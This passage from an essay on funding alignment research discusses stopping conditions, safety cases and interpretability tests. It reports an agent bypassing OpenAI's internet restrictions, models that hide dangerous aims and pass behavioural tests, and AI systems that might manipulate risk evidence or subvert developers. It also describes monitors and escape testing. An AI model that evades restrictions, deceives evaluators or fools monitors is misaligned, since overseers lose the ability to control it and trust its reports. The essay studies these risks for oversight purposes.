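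Hits-based giving doesn't require applicants to show that success is likely, but applicants and funders still need to say what success would achieve, because the case for a long shot depends on the size of the hit. A hits-based funder can learn little from a single failure, so it depends more than other funders on the quality of its reasoning beforehand. Karnofsky's worry about write-ups justifies keeping some of them private and accepting "we trust this researcher's judgement" as one reason for a grant. Open Philanthropy showed in 2016 that a funder can record serious doubts about an agenda and still fund it, as it did with MIRI's.

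A theory of impact is harder to write for curiosity-led science. The researcher Richard Ngo replied to Segerie that theories of impact are the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs create possibilities that nobody could have described in advance. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and that this alone was enough to recommend it. Nanda largely agreed.

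The historical examples are real, but they include only the cases where following curiosity succeeded. Ngo also goes beyond defending curiosity in general, because he claims that interpretability is the best route to understanding, which others can dispute. One commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* replied that people who want a general theory of deep learning should work on one directly, and that most alignment researchers know too little about the academic attempts to do so. Ngo's argument also leaves open how many people should follow their curiosity in the same direction, and he accepted that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

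A curiosity-led applicant can fill in the document honestly by writing that the steps from understanding to lower risk are unknown, then explaining why the questions are fundamental and why this team is likely to make progress on them. The funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget for such work and compare these proposals with one another. Applicants would then have no reason to pretend that a study of how networks learn is a plan for catching deceptive models.

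### Invented stories and easy explanations

If funders reward theories of impact, applicants will invent them. Nanda wrote his list in one to three hours, which suggests that such theories are quick to produce. The number or fluency of an applicant's theories is therefore poor evidence that any of them is true.

A reviewer can check whether a theory of impact has influenced the work by asking which experiments the team would change if the theory were false. Suppose a team is building a probe to catch deceptive models before release. If it learned that no developer would delay a release because of a probe, it should change the project, perhaps by looking for evidence that outsiders would find convincing. If it would run the same experiments anyway, it probably added the theory afterwards. The experiments may still be worth funding for some other reason.

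Reviewers may also prefer whatever is easiest to explain. Arb Research concedes that its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. It tries to include early and unclear ideas but generally fails. If funders relied on similar descriptions, they would miss the same ideas.

Candid applicants are at a disadvantage. Someone who lists five steps and gives each an 80 per cent chance has admitted to a 67 per cent chance of failure. A rival who writes only that the work "will improve our ability to detect deception" may depend on the same five steps, but reviewers won't multiply probabilities that aren't written down. Reviewers can correct for this by writing out the vaguer proposal's missing steps before comparing the two. They can also accept "we don't know" as an answer about a late step, and be more suspicious of applicants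 who claim to know everything.

Much of the resistance to written theories is resistance to demands for quick results. The advocate who wanted scoring rules suggested counting outputs per dollar, such as meetings, papers, videos or laws. If funders renewed alignment grants on that basis, they would favour people with easy questions, as in Wentworth's selection model. A theory of impact is a set of reasons, which an applicant can give years before there is anything to count. Someone working on eliciting latent knowledge could explain in two pages how an honest reporter would expose a deceptive system, even if they had no results for a long time. Another team could publish every month without being able to say whom the papers would help. A funder could support the first researcher for five years without requiring publications, and ask once a year whether any of the theory's assumptions had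 become less believable.

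## Asking for conditions under which an agenda would be stopped

Asking about assumptions every year changes little unless the funder and the researchers have agreed what would follow from a bad answer. By the time an assumption looks doubtful, the researchers have built careers on it and the funder has paid for several years of work, so both have reasons to accept a reassuring explanation. If they set a failure condition at the start, they make the decision before either side knows how the work will turn out. The condition needs to specify what observation would count against the agenda, when to check for it, what happens if it occurs, and who decides whether it has occurred.

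### One condition written out

A hypothetical team wants three years of funding to work on debate. It hopes that laypeople who read an argument between two AI systems will answer difficult questions correctly more often than laypeople who get advice from a single system. The table compares a stopping condition that a funder could use with one that it couldn't.

| Part | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
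| Observation | Debate turns out not to be promising | The readers of debates beat the readers with one adviser by less than 5 percentage points, with 400 answers from each group to questions that experts can settle and the readers can't |
| Date | As the field matures | Eighteen months after the grant starts |
| Consequence | The team would rethink its approach | The funder doesn't pay for the second half, apart from three months' salaries to publish the results |
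| Judge | The team | Two outside researchers, one of them a known sceptic of debate, who keep the questions secret until the test |

Under the vague condition, a team could count a one-point advantage as an early sign of promise. If it found no advantage, it could blame its instructions to the AI systems and ask for another year, and it might be right. The usable condition still allows that argument, but anyone who wants to depart from the agreement has to make it openly.

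A precise threshold can still mislead if the test is small. Suppose readers with one adviser get 60 per cent of the answers right, and debate raises this to 70 per cent. With 400 independent answers from each group, the measured advantage will fall below 5 points by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and the funder will stop a method that works. If debate makes no difference, the measured advantage will reach 5 points or more by chance about equally often. With 100 answers from each group, the probability of either mistake is about 23 per cent.

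Failing this test would be more informative to the funder than passing it. Experts know the answers, so a pass wouldn't show whether the method works when nobody can check and the AI systems have a reason to mislead. But a team whose method fails even when experts can check has lost much of its reason to expect success in the harder case.

Open Philanthropy's terms for renewing MIRI's 2016 grant came fairly close to a failure condition. They included a date and a consequence, but they asked for a stronger case without saying how strong it had to be. When one outside expert praised a MIRI result a year later, Open Philanthropy could reasonably treat this as the stronger case it had asked for.

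George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA in the mid-1970s, asked anyone proposing a research programme a list of questions now known as the Heilmeier Catechism. Most of them belong in a theory of impact, but in the last he asked for the "mid-term and final exams" that would check for success. In alignment the mid-term exam matters more, because the final one may be the use of a dangerous system. Answering Heilmeier's question means specifying what will be observed and when, but a funder still has to specify who will judge the result and what happens to a project that fails.

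### Lakatos and Feyerabend on giving up

Philosophers of science have argued over whether anyone can say in advance when to abandon a line of research. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos described science as a contest between research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its supporters protect and lesser hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away results already known. By this standard, a programme is degenerating if its researchers answer every bad result by saying that their method will work on larger models, and it never does.

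Lakatos nevertheless allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, because some programmes recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute him for most of a century. Then scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

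Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that such standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit. If scientists may wait for a recovery, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos replied in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) that a scientist may rationally stay with a losing programme but must not deny its poor public record. He added that journal editors should refuse papers that merely restate the old position or absorb counter-evidence by changing words, and that research foundations should refuse funding. Feyerabend objected in *Against Method* (1975) that Lakatos's standards are only for assessing the state of a programme, not for deciding what to do about it, so the penalties don't follow from them.

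Feyerabend seems right about the logic, since nobody in 1860 could have worked out how long Prout's supporters should persist. But a funder with a limited budget doesn't need to know that, because it can end its support on a set date without claiming that the idea is false. Lakatos's answer is more useful as a way to divide responsibility. The researcher may keep believing in the idea, the record stays public, and the funder decides separately whether to pay. Publishing a failure condition at the start makes the record much harder to deny later.

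### Tests that changed a team's course

In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and study their basic science. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does sparse coding, ideally with one feature for each concept. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so researchers couldn't easily tell how well the autoencoders worked.

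Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from that team, published an answer in March 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. They therefore chose a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, namely detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user has added a jailbreak. The detector had to work on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

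The main baseline was a linear probe, which reads all of the model's signals at a chosen point. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar ones for validation, and 3,850 from other datasets for the harder test. The training prompts contained four jailbreaks, and the harder test contained two different ones. Both sets also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as repeating it in capital letters, which a detector that only looked for alarming words would wrongly flag.

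The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The team then suspected that its sparse autoencoders had seen too few real conversations and trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues made a second attempt, as a team moving the goalposts might, but they kept the task and the baseline, improved only the tool, and reported that it still lost. They also reported that the features had helped them notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. They removed these differences before the final comparison, which may have spared the linear probe some mistakes and so slightly disadvantaged the sparse autoencoders.

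The team stopped giving priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It kept using them for tasks such as investigating puzzling behaviour, and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. It planned to study what changes between versions of a model, examine models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason before answering. Nanda announced the broader move to proxy tasks later in 2025. The team also said that it might return to sparse autoencoders if there were an important and tractable research direction, or real progress on the tool's core problems.

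This was only partly a failure condition. The team chose its test with a standard of success in mind: sparse autoencoders should beat the baseline, or at least come close while doing something clearly different. But Smith and colleagues don't attribute the decision to any score or date fixed in advance. They called their own result disheartening but insufficient by itself, and acted because other projects had also found negative results. The people who evaluated the tool had also built it, and a funder can't count on researchers in that position to decide against their own work, as this team did.

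One of those other projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match several of the tool's apparent successes. Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on it, so it wasn't fully independent confirmation. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that the results had become "substantially more negative" than in an earlier write-up, and that the usual measure of progress, how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's signals, may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer designs had improved on that measure, so a funder who had asked for nothing else would have thought the agenda was going well.

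Some researchers concluded from these strong baselines that interpretability as a whole beats simpler methods less often than they had thought. One failed test can support cutting back work on a tool, an agenda or a whole field, so it helps to write down beforehand which of these a failure would affect.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set a condition for pausing the training of the company's models, which has the same form as a condition for stopping a research agenda. The policy tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the company's ability to comply. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version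 3.0, in February 2026. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointed out that Anthropic did not lower any of the protections it already had.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of problems. The thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

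Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest of RAND's security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

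In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in April with the same main sections.

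The old pledge had a clear consequence, but the observation that would trigger it turned out to be hard to make. Anthropic, which would have borne that consequence, was also the judge, and it could rewrite the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes in the company's favour that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. It also admits that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Readers who discussed the defence disagreed about whether an earlier explanation of such policies, which mentioned delaying development "if needed", had promised a pause regardless of what competitors did.

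A revision clause would have prevented much of this dispute by specifying who may change the condition, how much notice they must give, and when the condition lapses. The new policy includes a mild version of such a clause for its roadmap, in which Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't achieve it.

Anthropic's account is more candid than most. The company compared the policy with its original theory of change and said which parts had worked, including stronger safeguards at Anthropic and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the pledge when doing so was hardest.

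The argument about competition is weak when applied to an ordinary research grant, because no careless rival gains a dangerous lead if a funder stops paying for the debate project. Ambiguous observations are a problem for funders too, but they are a better reason to write conditions carefully than to give up on conditions.

### Making the team argue for going on

With a failure condition, work continues until something goes wrong, whereas a system that needs a safety case doesn't go into use until there is an adequate one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

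On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It had just paused training of its most capable models, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

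A Chinese news report on the guidelines, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how they would work:

- The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
- Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, among them the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto.
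- If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The automatic pause has all four parts of a failure condition, and a clock determines whether the condition has been met. The review by senior leaders depends much more on people who have reasons to want the run to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

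A funder could reverse the burden of proof by paying out a grant in stages, each only after the team has argued for it. A critic would then no longer have to prove that the agenda had failed. A colleague of the applicant could be paid for a few days' work to write the case against funding the next stage.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks companies will use safety cases for safetywashing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also doubts promises to stop later, since slowing down today is better evidence that a company is willing to stop. He prefers immediate legal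 limits, such as a six-month delay before anyone may use a new model for AI research.

Part of Westover's case concerns rules that block only deployment, and OpenAI's guidelines also cover training, but his point about missing knowledge applies to both. A required document can't supply scientific knowledge that doesn't exist, though a good dissent would put the gap on record. Outsiders could also judge how seriously a company takes its reviews by how many cases the reviewers have rejected. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that carrying out the full list would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That is sound advice for any failure condition, because a near miss is often the only warning.

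### Failures that nobody can see in time

All of these arrangements depend on observable evidence. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic warned that pessimistic scenarios may at first look optimistic and that the signs of one may be "sudden and hard to spot". A model that hides its aims could pass the debate team's test and every other test until it had a chance to act.

Passing a behavioural test may be only weak evidence that a model has no dangerous aims. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model hides such aims. Suppose also that a model without them would pass the test 95 per cent of the time, and a model hiding them would pass 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the reviewer's estimate should fall only to 28.9 per cent. A failure condition tied to this test would rarely take effect when it should, because a model with hidden aims would fail only 10 per cent of the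 time.

The funder can ask for tests of the assumptions instead. The debate team assumes that an opponent will expose a false claim. It could instruct one system to defend a plan with a planted flaw, then measure how often the other system finds the flaw and the readers understand the objection. If planted flaws regularly get through, the team already has reason to doubt the assumption, whatever future models are like. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one a capable system chose itself, so success proves less than failure here too.

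OpenAI has begun to test some of its own assumptions in this way. It relies on isolating models during training, so it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break out of their restrictions or contact agents they are meant to be separated from. It also relies on monitors that read what a model thinks and does, so it evaluates how reliably they could notice a problem. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If models became harder to monitor from one version to the next, developers could stop relying on the monitors before any model had evaded them.

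Another possibility is adversarial review, in which someone outside the team tries to break its argument. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
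- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If they did, people could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the one before it, because a record of no attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have noticed one. Splitting the argument into separate claims lets the assessors challenge the one it depends on most.

The terms are a reasonable model for reviewers of research grants, with some limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level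 access that Sam Altman had pledged in September.

These tests are also more useful if they are run early. In its new policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Analysts would then have to consider that much of the key evidence might be suspect. A funder that puts off the difficult tests until systems are more capable may no longer be able to trust the results.

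Some assumptions will remain untestable, and an applicant should be able to say so without automatically losing the grant. But the funder then shouldn't rely on the agenda to protect against the danger it addresses. The funder might also spend part of the money on making a test possible, for instance by paying another team to build more realistic examples of hidden misalignment.

### Theory and long horizons

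Theorists often worry that a failure condition would end good ideas too soon. They argue that science advances through productive mistakes, with many partly wrong proposals each capturing a piece of the answer. Copernicus's sun-centred system did not at first predict the planets' positions better than the earth-centred one, so a funder who demanded better predictions within three years would have dropped it.

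That is a good argument against demanding quick results, but a theory can also fail on theoretical grounds. Someone may prove that a method can't reach its goal under its own assumptions. A counterexample may survive every attempt to repair the theory, or the central definition may apply to no system anyone is likely to build. Computer scientists redirected a great deal of effort after proving that whole families of techniques can't settle the best-known open question in their field. For the same reason, some people in alignment want a few researchers to look for proofs that the problem is unsolvable. Otherwise every project in the field depends on the problem being solvable.

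The consequence of meeting a stopping condition can also be mild. Prout's idea needed only a few people to remember it for a century, not a large and growing budget. A funder can cut an agenda from a team to one researcher, pay for a clear record of what the team tried, and say what would justify expanding the agenda again.

A long horizon is an assumption that a reviewer can question. If a theorist expects to need twenty years but expects dangerous systems in eight, the theorist should explain how an unfinished theory would help. Perhaps AI systems could complete it, or the early results could be useful by themselves. If the theorist expects dangerous systems much later, the reviewer can disagree with that forecast without disputing the mathematics.

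Suppose five theorists want to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction. They could agree with their funder that three outside mathematicians, one of them from a competing agenda, will review the work after five years. If the mathematicians find that nobody outside the team has used the definition, and that the team hasn't resolved the main counterexample known at the start, the funder will pay for one position instead of five.
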